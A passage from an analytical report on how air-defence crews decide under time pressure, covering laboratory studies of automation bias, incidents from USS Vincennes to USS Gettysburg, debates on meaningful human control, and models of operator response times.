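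Officers can decide quickly by recognition because the first response that comes to mind is usually workable. Checking that response takes longer, because they have to look for another explanation of what they see or imagine what will happen next. When they have less time, they are likely to skip these checks and act on the first match. That works for a typical missile attack but can be disastrous when an airliner looks like one.

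The luggage experiment offers some support for this concern, although its participants were novices. Rieger and colleagues hid 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds to search, participants found weapons equally well anywhere in the image. With 5 seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter. Time pressure made them depend more on what they expected to see. A crew expecting ballistic missiles from the north might have the same trouble with a glider that arrives from the west.

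Experienced officers also make ordinary memory mistakes. In realistic simulations described by Morrison and colleagues, teams confused track 7003 with track 7033 and remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later. Time pressure and ambiguous information made such biases worse.

Klein argues that experts' ability to recognise situations is a strength that armies should train and support. The evidence for how experts decide is good, but it comes largely from their own accounts, and people may forget an option they rejected quickly. It also shows little about how often experts are right. Klein acknowledges that researchers in his field choose tasks without a single right answer and treat the experts' own methods as the standard. Air defence questions often do have a single right answer, such as whether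 a track is an airliner.

Morrison and colleagues tested whether better displays could help crews. Eight teams of experienced Navy officers each worked through two crowded, fast-moving scenarios with their usual displays and two with a prototype display added. The prototype showed where each track had been and which weapons could reach it, and listed evidence for and against treating it as a threat. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios, and were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Late in the scenarios, it made no difference to how many critical tracks they identified, perhaps because these had become obvious.

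That makes the result encouraging for short engagements, where early recognition matters most. But the Navy tested all the new displays together, so nobody can tell which ones helped. Officers also still had to read the displays. Observers found them attending to the prototype in two thirds of minute-by-minute checks.

Experience can't fully make up for delays in the equipment either. In *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, Thirtyacre (2021) put people experienced in air combat into a simulator and delayed the response to their controls by up to 1.25 seconds. In high-speed fights, their average combat success score fell from 0.539 with no delay to 0.133 with the longest. Air-defence operators don't steer the interceptor, so their performance might not fall as far, but if their display lags behind a turning missile, they too are reacting to out-of-date information.

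### When a machine gives advice

Automatic advice seems an obvious way to help an operator who is short of time, but it also invites automation bias.

In half of the luggage trials, a computer aid indicated whether there was a weapon in the bag. It was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. Participants were right 88.3% of the time by themselves and 86.3% with the aid. When there was no weapon, they searched less of the image with the aid.

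Shortening the time limit didn't make people rely on the aid more. Rieger and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which much tighter limits and highly reliable aids led people to follow the advice more, which improved their results. Their participants may have relied on the aid less because they could do the task better without it.

In the face-matching experiment, Hua and colleagues used a much more accurate machine, a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and told the participants so. People were right 65.3% of the time before seeing the system's answer. They could then change their own answer, and their accuracy rose to 78.9%. They would have reached 92.3% by always accepting the system's answer.

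People often rejected the machine's advice when it was right, and they sometimes gave up a correct answer when the machine was wrong. When the machine was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of cases where they had been guessing, but in only 7% of cases where they had felt certain.

When the machine was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% after they saw its advice in the 2-second condition and by 31% in the 10-second condition. People also changed their answers more often when they had less time to look. But the difference in how far they accepted the machine's errors wasn't statistically significant, and each condition had only two such errors, so the evidence for an effect of time pressure is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In an earlier version with easier faces, the results followed the expected pattern but weren't significant either.

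In both experiments, people working with a machine performed somewhere between the person alone and the machine alone. Adding a person to a machine that is more accurate than they are can therefore make decisions less accurate, at least when the person has no information that the machine lacks. Hua and colleagues cite other research in which statistically combining independent human and machine answers gave better results than either alone. An air-defence system could ask for the operator's opinion before showing its own, although that would take up some of the time available to decide.

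The photographs had also disappeared by the time the machine gave its answer, so participants couldn't look again. An operator who gets a recommendation two seconds before the deadline would similarly have little choice but to trust either the machine or a first impression.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 participants to match friendly units to enemy targets, with help from automation that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Correct advice made decisions faster. When the more reliable system gave wrong advice, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With the less reliable system, errors reduced accuracy for both kinds of help. The researchers recommended that designers who can't guarantee reliable decisions help users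 inspect the underlying data instead.

That advice is sensible if users have time to inspect the data. Vallières and colleagues gave some of their students a table that logged every change on the radar display. In each four-minute scenario, it logged 33 changes, only eight of which mattered. The table didn't reduce the number of missed changes, and hostile aircraft hit the ship more often than when students worked without it. Students with the table rated their mental workload at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the others, and they missed more changes that they had looked at. They spent only 2.4% of their time looking at the table.

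In a second experiment, the table did help students whose only task was to detect changes. This suggests that designers should test an aid with operators who are as busy as a real crew. The Navy's prototype passed such a test, perhaps because it left officers with less to remember. Its users were also experts, so the two studies can't show whether the display or the training made the difference.

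### How well do students stand in for crews?

Much of this evidence comes from people with very little practice. The students defending the simulated frigate had a short tutorial and eight three-minute training scenarios, and the whole experiment took two hours. Klein argues that laboratory experiments with novices and artificial tasks do not produce useful findings.

Hua and colleagues cite a study in which professional facial examiners, like novices, did worse with 2 seconds of viewing than with 30. They also note that job experience doesn't automatically make people better at matching faces. The Navy's experienced teams also had lapses of memory and attention under pressure. The laboratory results are therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of mistake crews will make, though a poor one to their frequency.

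Unlike students, real operators know their equipment, work in teams and can prepare for likely attacks before anything appears on the display. But people tend to miss targets that they rarely see, and a battery's operators may spend months looking at harmless aircraft, whereas half of the bags in the luggage experiment contained a weapon. The pressure of a laboratory deadline may also differ from the fear of killing someone by mistake. According to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, trained operators who match faces usually have no strict time limit, but they feel pressure because they are responsible for the consequences.

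Hypersonic weapons may also reduce the advantage of experience. Experts are fast because they have seen similar situations before, and few crews have faced a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon. Until they have practised against realistic simulations of one, they will most quickly recognise the patterns of ballistic missiles and slower aircraft.

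## What have crews done with seconds or minutes to decide?

Combat crews have faced choices similar to those in laboratory studies, but with lives at stake. Official inquiries and first-hand accounts show how long some of them had to decide and how they used the time. Most of the tracks they had to judge were aircraft or subsonic missiles. Patriot crews in Ukraine and Qatar have faced much faster targets, but less is publicly known about what they did.

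### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators used recordings from the ship's Aegis system to compare what the consoles had displayed with what the crew remembered. Their findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments by General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed them.

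The cruiser was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided. He spent most of that time concentrating on the gunboats and a fouled gun, and Crist estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide.

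The misidentification had begun early, when an operator sent a friend-or-foe query and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use. The airliner wasn't transmitting that code. The operator had set the equipment to query the area around the airfield, and it didn't automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the crew entered the track as an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner.

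Rogers had permission to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres). An officer urged him to fire then, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm an attacking fighter. The aircraft was covering five to six miles a minute, so waiting until it was 10 miles away gained him about two minutes. Against a missile flying at 2 kilometres per second, waiting over the same distance would have gained about nine seconds.

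As the aircraft came closer, the sailor who kept the air picture up to date began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although his own console showed it climbing steadily. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the same readout on his own console. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had found reliable.

The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The adviser had time to glance at a readout but didn't. When Rogers gave the order, the airliner was about nine miles away, above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

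Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the crew believed that an F-14 was attacking, their minds may have rejected information that didn't fit. Crist also pointed to fatigue, stress and a change in crew positions. Rogers had put his best air-defence officer beside him as an adviser, and a less experienced officer had taken over a post that should have provided a second check.

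Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because a climbing aircraft at that range could still attack. He added that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Local guidance required crews to label every track that started in Iran as an assumed enemy. An airliner from Iran therefore kept that label unless the crew found evidence that it was civilian, and they had little time to look. If Crowe was right, this default had largely decided the matter before Rogers turned his attention to the aircraft. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance.

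One reason the Navy favoured early fire was the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark. The ship failed to fire at an Iraqi aircraft before the aircraft's missiles hit it, and 37 sailors died. Commanders then received revised rules stressing that they didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

Both reviewers judged Rogers's decision reasonable given the information he had. Crowe held Iran principally responsible because its gunboats had started the fight and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. He also found that Aegis had collected accurate data. But its large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so officers had to check another display. Crowe recommended examining ways to add that information to the large screens.

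### HMS Gloucester, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm, a subsonic anti-ship missile, towards the American battleship USS Missouri. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester detected a fast-moving contact leaving the coast 21 miles away. According to The Gazette, Britain's official public record, the destroyer's operations team had within a minute identified it as a Silkworm and fired two Sea Dart missiles, which destroyed it.

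Accounts of the timing differ. A Royal Navy commander told reporters that the ship had fired less than 50 seconds after detection, according to an Associated Press report quoted on the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Defense Media Network describes a slower process, in which operators and an area command centre exchanged information for nearly a minute before the information reached Gloucester. The engagement took about a minute and a half from detection to destruction. A missile travelling at 2 kilometres per second would have covered the 21 miles in less than 20 seconds.

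The hard part was telling the missile from a friendly aircraft. American A-6 attack aircraft had been flying home over the same coast, and they looked much like a Silkworm on radar and moved at a similar speed. Height was the most useful difference, but the radar that first showed the track didn't measure it. The ship's anti-air warfare officer, Michael Riley, said he believed almost at once that the track was a missile, though he couldn't properly explain why.

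Klein, who developed the recognition-primed decision model, later analysed the case. Riley thought he had seen the track accelerate, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein's explanation is that radar reflections from the land hid the low-flying missile for longer than they hid aircraft flying higher. The missile therefore first appeared further out to sea than an A-6 would have, which could have made it seem unusually fast. Riley had watched many aircraft cross that coast and may have noticed the difference without being able to name it.

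This reconstruction is plausible, but nobody can confirm what Riley noticed. Officers can feel equally certain when they are wrong, as those on Vincennes did.

It is also unclear whether the interception saved the battleship, because the missile, though correctly identified, might have missed anyway. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, Missouri's crew had released decoys that confused the missile's guidance, and the missile crossed close behind the ship.

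In the same attack, Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanx guns to automatic engagement, but they didn't fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The frigate USS Jarrett also had its Phalanx in an automatic mode. That gun fired at Missouri's decoys, and some of its rounds hit Missouri.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

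During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times, the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to Britain's Ministry of Defence. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

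The ministry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have used, and the Tornado's flight path met the criteria. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace.

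The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The ministry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. This is the clearest evidence in any of these episodes that more time to decide might have prevented a wrongful engagement. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have killed the crew while they waited.

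On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It judged all nine engagements against Iraqi ballistic missiles successful or probably successful. It also found that friend-or-foe identification had worked poorly and that batteries had too little information from other units about nearby aircraft. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

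The nine missile engagements took place amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A computer that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms over that many flights, so an error rate that looks tiny in a test can still be a serious problem when many aircraft are flying.

Hawley helped the US Army investigate how its crews had contributed to these losses. He found that they had trusted the automation without question, and he blamed their training as much as the software. The Army trained crews largely through repeated drills, which taught them to follow a procedure but not to judge an unclear track. Hawley argues that supervising a computer takes more expertise than following a procedure, because the supervisor must recognise when the computer is likely to be wrong.

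He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. By that standard, the crew's authority to refuse the engagement did little to protect the Tornado, because their training had given them few ways to use the minute they had.

Hawley's diagnosis fits the laboratory evidence on automation bias, but researchers can't isolate one cause of a wartime loss as they can in an experiment. With working communications, the same crew might have seen that the track was friendly.

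### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The US Navy has since made a similar mistake, despite decades of studying the Vincennes case. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had used afterburners to try to outrun it.

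Gettysburg's crew believed both jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The Houthis had attacked the strike group with drones and cruise missiles that night, sooner than the crew had expected. Fortune (2024) reported after the shootdown that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide.

The Navy's investigators wrote that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent.

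Faulty equipment had helped mislead the crew. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent failures in the ship's friend-or-foe system and in Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft. The watch team didn't know the friend-or-foe system wasn't working. They had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

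Those faults made a friendly aircraft's silence look like a sign that it wasn't friendly. Gettysburg's crew believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and they tagged the two jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account before the Navy released its report. His Station HYPO article, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, relies on conversations with people he didn't name, so it deserves more caution than the Navy's investigation. By his account, one operator had received a friendly reply from the first jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the jet reappeared, the crew identified it as an incoming missile.

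Eyer also writes that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly but didn't insist strongly enough. If Eyer is right, several people had correctly identified the jet before the ship fired, but no report reached the captain in a form that made him stop.

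Events after the first shot are better documented. Gettysburg fired its two missiles within about a minute. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the strike group's commander, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

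The strike group used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts without asking and a superior intervenes only to stop a mistake. This is management by exception applied to people instead of machines, and it has the same weakness, which is that the power to intervene adds safety only if the superior is following the engagement closely enough to use it. Gettysburg could keep firing while its superiors were still working out what had happened.

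The cruiser had also been separated from the ships and aircraft it was protecting. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and its crew had missed the planning for that day's attack on the Houthis. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human causes: a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" and cohesion. It omits the equipment faults, although officials told reporters that other ships had the same friend-or-foe problem and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

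### Patriot crews against fast missiles

Ukraine reported its first interception of a Kinzhal, Russia's air-launched ballistic missile, on 4 May 2023, and US officials later confirmed that a Patriot had shot it down. On 16 May Ukraine claimed to have intercepted six in one night, which Russia denied. Neither claim included a timeline of what the operators saw or did.

These interceptions show that Patriot and its crews can stop a missile with a very high top speed, at least when it follows a fairly predictable path. They don't show how much the operators did, because crews may have approved each shot or let the automatic mode fire.

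Ukraine's later claim of 30 interceptions among 117 hypersonic missiles is an even weaker measure of crew performance. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson point out that the areas covered by Ukraine's defences and the supply of interceptors are unknown. A missile that hits a city with no Patriot nearby lowers the interception rate even though no crew had a chance to fire. If batteries had been within reach of only half the missiles, the same 30 interceptions would mean a success rate of just over 50% where crews could act.

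A better figure for time comes from Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar at which Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles on 23 June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters three days later that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to protect the base, the oldest a 28-year-old captain. He said they knew they would have about two minutes to succeed or fail. Qatari Patriot crews fired alongside them.

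President Trump said the defenders shot down 13 of the missiles and let the other go because it wasn't heading anywhere dangerous. In July the Pentagon acknowledged that one missile had hit the base, causing limited damage. Letting a harmless missile pass can be a sound way to save interceptors, but the defenders have to predict accurately where it will land, which is harder if it can turn.

The crews at Al Udeid also had advantages that Vincennes and Gettysburg lacked. They had warning that an attack was likely, most people had left the base, and Qatar had closed its airspace, so a fast track coming from Iran was very unlikely to be an airliner. The crews had done much of the identification before Iran launched the missiles, and could use the two minutes mainly to stop them.

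### Did short windows cause the mistakes?

| Episode | Time available | Friendly or civilian aircraft nearby | Decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 4 minutes, with less than 1 for the final decision | Yes | Wrong |
| Gloucester, 1991 | About 1 minute | Yes | Right |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Yes | Wrong |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Enough to prevent the shootdown, according to investigators | Yes | Wrong |
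| Al Udeid, 2025 | About 2 minutes | Few, if any | Right, though one missile got through |

The crews that made mistakes didn't consistently have less time than those that decided correctly. Gloucester's crew had about as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but only Gloucester's crew decided correctly. Rogers had longer than either and still shot down an airliner. Five episodes chosen because they are well known can't establish a statistical relationship, but they count against the idea that wrongful engagements happen simply because crews run out of time.

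Misidentification is a more consistent cause. In every wrongful engagement, friend-or-foe equipment gave a misleading reply or none, and the crew was expecting an attack. The operators had some reason to believe the track was hostile, and they didn't find or didn't hear about the evidence that it wasn't. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for that evidence or pass it on.

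Workload determines how much of the available time a crew can spend deciding. Rogers knew about the aircraft for four minutes but was fighting gunboats for most of them, which had much the same effect as a shorter warning. On Gettysburg, a helicopter landing removed part of the radar coverage at a critical time. A calculation based on missile speed and radar range gives the longest time an operator could spend on a decision, and a busy crew may have far less.

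Short decision windows make it harder to recover from a bad identification, even when they don't cause it. This was particularly true over Iraq, where, given more time, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to correct its mistake. Crowe also listed the "compression of time" among the problems Rogers couldn't control. With a few more minutes, Rogers's crew might have contacted air traffic controllers or noticed that the F-14 code had never returned.

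For a hypersonic weapon, this makes the last few seconds a poor time to begin identifying a track. The invented battery's best window was 30 seconds, about as long as the crew of the Vincennes had after the first false report of a descent. A crew that starts with a mistaken belief is unlikely to change its mind in that time, but 30 seconds might be enough to stop a mistake if the crew already knows which aircraft are nearby and which equipment has failed.

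A hypersonic missile's speed may also make some misidentifications less likely. No airliner flies at Mach 5, so a reliable speed measurement would keep a crew from confusing the two, as the Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. But Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile in 2003, even though the jet was far slower. A difference in speed protects other aircraft only if the system measures their speed correctly and applies sensible criteria to it.

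### Has automation already emptied the operator's role?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by the international relations researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examines 28 air-defence systems and several well-known failures, including Vincennes and the Patriot losses. It argues that as the systems became more automated, operators stopped controlling each step and began supervising a process they could neither fully follow nor question in time.

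In Bode and Watts's view, operators can control an engagement only if they understand how the system reaches its recommendations, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have time to examine a recommendation before acting on it. Operators who lack these can still press the button, but they exercise little judgement in doing so. Bode and Watts also worry that armed forces have used such systems for so long that governments now accept this weak form of control as normal.

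The Tornado case fits their argument closely. The crew had the authority to refuse, but they lacked an adequate picture of the airspace, and their training encouraged them to trust the computer. American officials have accepted part of the reasoning. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively approves a system's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation, in which case the relevant decision comes earlier.

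The Vincennes shootdown is a less clear case of automation failure. The computer had the correct altitude, but a crew member reported a descent that wasn't happening, and Rogers and his officers decided to fire. Better displays might have exposed the error, so the way the crew and machines worked together was part of the problem. Removing the automation wouldn't have solved it, because a crew could also ignore a correct readout on a much simpler system.

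The main reply to Bode and Watts is that crews have made sound decisions in very little time, and have done more than press a button on cue. Riley correctly identified a missile that looked like an aircraft. Rogers, before his fatal mistake, resisted a recommendation to fire at 20 miles because one piece of evidence was missing. The soldiers at Al Udeid carried out a complicated defence in about two minutes.

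But only some of this is evidence about highly automated systems. Gloucester's team identified the missile themselves, so their success shows that experienced people can judge quickly, but not whether they can correct a computer as quickly. Caine's account of Al Udeid doesn't separate the soldiers' choices from Patriot's automatic functions. Refuting Bode and Watts more directly would require cases in which a computer recommended a wrongful engagement and the crew stopped it in time.

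Patriot operators may well have prevented disasters by rejecting tracks that wrongly identified an aircraft as a missile. In such a case the aircraft lands as planned, and the pilot may never know that anything happened.

Bode and Watts therefore have a strong case that an operator's approval can be empty, but a weaker one that it usually is. Hawley's work suggests that whether it is empty depends in large part on training and system design. It doesn't show how much either could help if the time to decide fell to five seconds.

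### Why failures are better documented than successes

When a crew shoots down an airliner or a friendly jet by mistake, investigators collect recordings, question witnesses and reconstruct the engagement second by second. The public usually learns of a successful missile interception from the armed service that carried it out, often within days and with few technical details.

Early accounts can be badly wrong. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe told the public that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's investigation found that it had been climbing within the corridor at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The errors came to light because the disaster led people to examine the recordings. The first account of Al Udeid also changed, even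 though the defence had largely succeeded.

Official inquiries are also biased. The US military investigated the Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents itself, and it had reasons to protect its reputation and its equipment. Reviewers excused the Vincennes captain in 1988, while investigators blamed the Gettysburg captain in 2025. Both the facts and the political setting differed between the two cases, and the Navy has blacked out many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg report. The report's finding that the crew had enough time is still valuable, partly because blaming enemy pressure would have been more comfortable for the Navy.

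This uneven record makes it impossible to calculate how often crews decide correctly, because nobody has published how many times operators correctly held fire or how many false alarms they rejected. Missed threats are easier to identify because a missile that gets through causes damage, but investigators may struggle to tell whether the operator, the radar or a shortage of interceptors was responsible.

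Armed forces could learn more by examining successful and uneventful engagements as closely as they examine disasters. They could compare console recordings with the operators' accounts and note when each person formed a view, what the display showed and whether anyone challenged the computer. Fogarty's team did this for Vincennes and found that the witnesses' memories differed from the tapes.

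## How can the responses of experienced operators be modelled?

The few engagements with a detailed public record can't show how often a trained crew would respond within 5 or 8 seconds, so anyone who needs such a figure has to model the crew. Analysts can fit curves to recorded response times, simulate the steps of the job, use statistics to infer which cues experts rely on, or train a program on experts' choices. Nobody appears to have published such a model fitted to operators facing manoeuvring hypersonic weapons. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear control rooms, simulated ships and military medicine.

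### Response-time curves

An operator who faces the same decision many times will take a different time on each occasion. Most answers come close to a typical time, and a few take much longer. Analysts often describe this lopsided spread with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The chance of an answer within a decision window of *W* seconds is then:

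*P = Φ(ln(W/m)/σ)*

Here *m* is the median time, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, which measures how widely the times vary. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. To fit the curve, an analyst times many answers and takes the logarithm of each time. The average of the logarithms, converted back to seconds, gives *m*, and their standard deviation gives σ.

Suppose an operator has a median response time of 10 seconds and a σ of 0.5, both invented values. The chance of responding in time is about 99% in a 30-second window (the invented battery's best), 33% in an 8-second window, and 8% in a 5-second window (the battery's shortest).

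Training that cut the median response time from 10 seconds to 7 would barely change the results of a drill with a 30-second limit, because nearly everyone already answers in time. In an 8-second window it would raise the chance of answering in time from 33% to 61%, and in a 5-second window from 8% to 25%. A force that tests its crews only with long deadlines could miss this benefit.

Safety analysts at nuclear power plants have used curves like this for decades, to estimate whether a control-room crew will respond before an emergency damages the plant. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a version called HCR/ORE. The name combines the Human Cognitive Reliability model with the Operator Reliability Experiments, which timed crews in simulators. The chance that the crew does not respond is:

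*P = 1 − Φ(ln(W/T½)/σ)*

*T½* is the crew's median response time. To find *W*, the analyst takes the time from the start of the emergency to the undesired outcome, then subtracts the delay before the first cue appears and the time needed to carry out the action. The calculation is much the same as for the missile battery, except that the deadline here is damage to the reactor.

The original Human Cognitive Reliability model of 1984 used a different curve:

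*P = exp{−[(W/T½ − γ)/η]^β}*

The model's constants γ, η and β depend on the type of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is a practised routine, rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour means working out an unfamiliar problem. For rule-based behaviour, γ is 0.6, η is 0.601 and β is 0.9. The constant γ sets the earliest possible response as a fraction of the median, so in the model a crew following a known procedure with a median response time of 10 seconds cannot respond in under 6 seconds.

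Analysts using the original model also adjust the median response time for experience, stress and the quality of the displays. The median is 22% shorter for expert operators than for average ones, and 44% longer in a grave emergency. Together, these adjustments raise a median of 10 seconds to 11.2 seconds, so in this model experience doesn't fully offset the effect of the emergency.

*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) checked the curve against timings from a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. It found that the basic framework agreed with the timings, but that the results were very sensitive to the type of behaviour the analyst chose. For example, if the median response time is 10 seconds and the crew has 30 seconds to respond, the formula gives a chance of no response of less than 0.1% for skill-based behaviour, 3% for rule-based and 8% for knowledge-based.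 A ballistic missile on a familiar path might call for a practised routine, but a glider that turns late might present a new problem, and an analyst who has never watched a crew face one would have to guess which type applies.

The spread of times matters as much as the median. *InSight-R* (2025), a method for finding risky steps in nuclear control rooms, uses a fixed σ of 0.28, which it describes as empirically validated for nuclear operations. With that value, 95% of answers arrive within 1.6 times the median. With the invented 0.5, it takes 2.3 times the median to reach 95%. Applying each model to the battery's windows, with a median of 10 seconds throughout, gives these chances of an answer:

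| Decision window | Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | Lognormal, σ = 0.28 | Original HCR, rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 99% | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 13 s | 70% | 83% | 68% |
| 8 s | 33% | 21% | 31% |
| 5 s | 8% | Under 1% | 0% |

Consistency helps only when the window is longer than the crew's usual time. In a shorter window, a consistent crew is consistently late.

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) reports that response times fit an ex-Gaussian distribution, the sum of a normally distributed delay and an exponentially distributed one, better than a lognormal. An ex-Gaussian with the same mean, spread and skew as the lognormal with a σ of 0.5 gives a 7% chance of a response within 5 seconds, compared with 8% for the lognormal. In this example, the choice of distribution matters much less than the value of σ.

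Analysts can also underestimate response times by leaving out missed deadlines. Suppose the same operator works against an 8-second deadline and the experimenter records only the responses made in time. Their median will be about 6 seconds, because the slower two thirds are missing. The experimenter could then report a median of 6 seconds when the true median is 10. A sound fit includes each missed deadline as a time known only to be longer than 8 seconds.

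Even a well-fitted curve of response times does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so an operator who approves everything within a second would look excellent.

### Simulating the steps of the job

Analysts who have no timings for a whole engagement can estimate its duration by adding up the times of smaller steps. The psychologists Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell popularised this approach in the 1980s with a model that treats a person as a set of simple processors. Seeing a signal takes about 100 milliseconds, a basic mental step 70 and a basic movement 70. The total of 240 milliseconds is close to the 231 that Woods and colleagues measured.

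The US Army's Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT) applies the idea to whole missions. An analyst lays out the job as a network of tasks, gives each task an average time, a spread and a chance of error, and rates how heavily it loads the operator's eyes, ears, mind and hands. The program simulates the mission many times, drawing new task times on each run. The analyst can then see how often the crew finishes in time and when someone has too much to do at once.

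A small invented network shows what this kind of model adds to a response-time curve. An operator has to notice the track, check its identity, decide and press the button, and each step averages 2.5 seconds. One track in five also requires a call to another unit, which takes 8 seconds. These calls raise the average response time from 10 seconds to only 11.6, but a response that includes one takes about 18. If the window is 13 seconds, the operator doesn't have time to get a second opinion on the tracks that most need it. An analyst could then use the network to test a remedy before anyone builds it, such as a display that shows the other unit's answer automatically.

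The spread in total response time depends on how the step times vary together. Suppose the four steps take 10 seconds in total on average, and each has a standard deviation of 1.25 seconds. If the steps vary independently, slow steps are often offset by quick ones, and the total has a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. If the step times rise and fall together, for example because a tired operator is slow at everything, the standard deviation is 5 seconds. On a bell-curve approximation, the chance of finishing all four steps within 5 seconds is about 2% in the first case and 16% in the second. To tell which case is right, the analyst needs timings of people doing the whole job, because separate timings of each step don't show how the steps vary together.

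*Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, by Yang, Boring and Park, gives distributions for how long elementary steps take in nuclear operations. They are meant for HUNTER, a framework that simulates an operator as an emergency develops. Air defence would need its own library of steps, because reading a reactor gauge and judging a radar track may have little in common except eye movements.

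A bigger weakness is that the analyst decides which steps are in the network. The manual is the natural source for these steps, but crews under pressure don't always follow it. A network for USS Vincennes would probably have included a check of the airliner's altitude, which the captain's air-defence adviser had time to make but didn't. Experts also recognise a familiar situation in one step where the manual has five, so a network can represent them as slower, as well as more careful, than they are.

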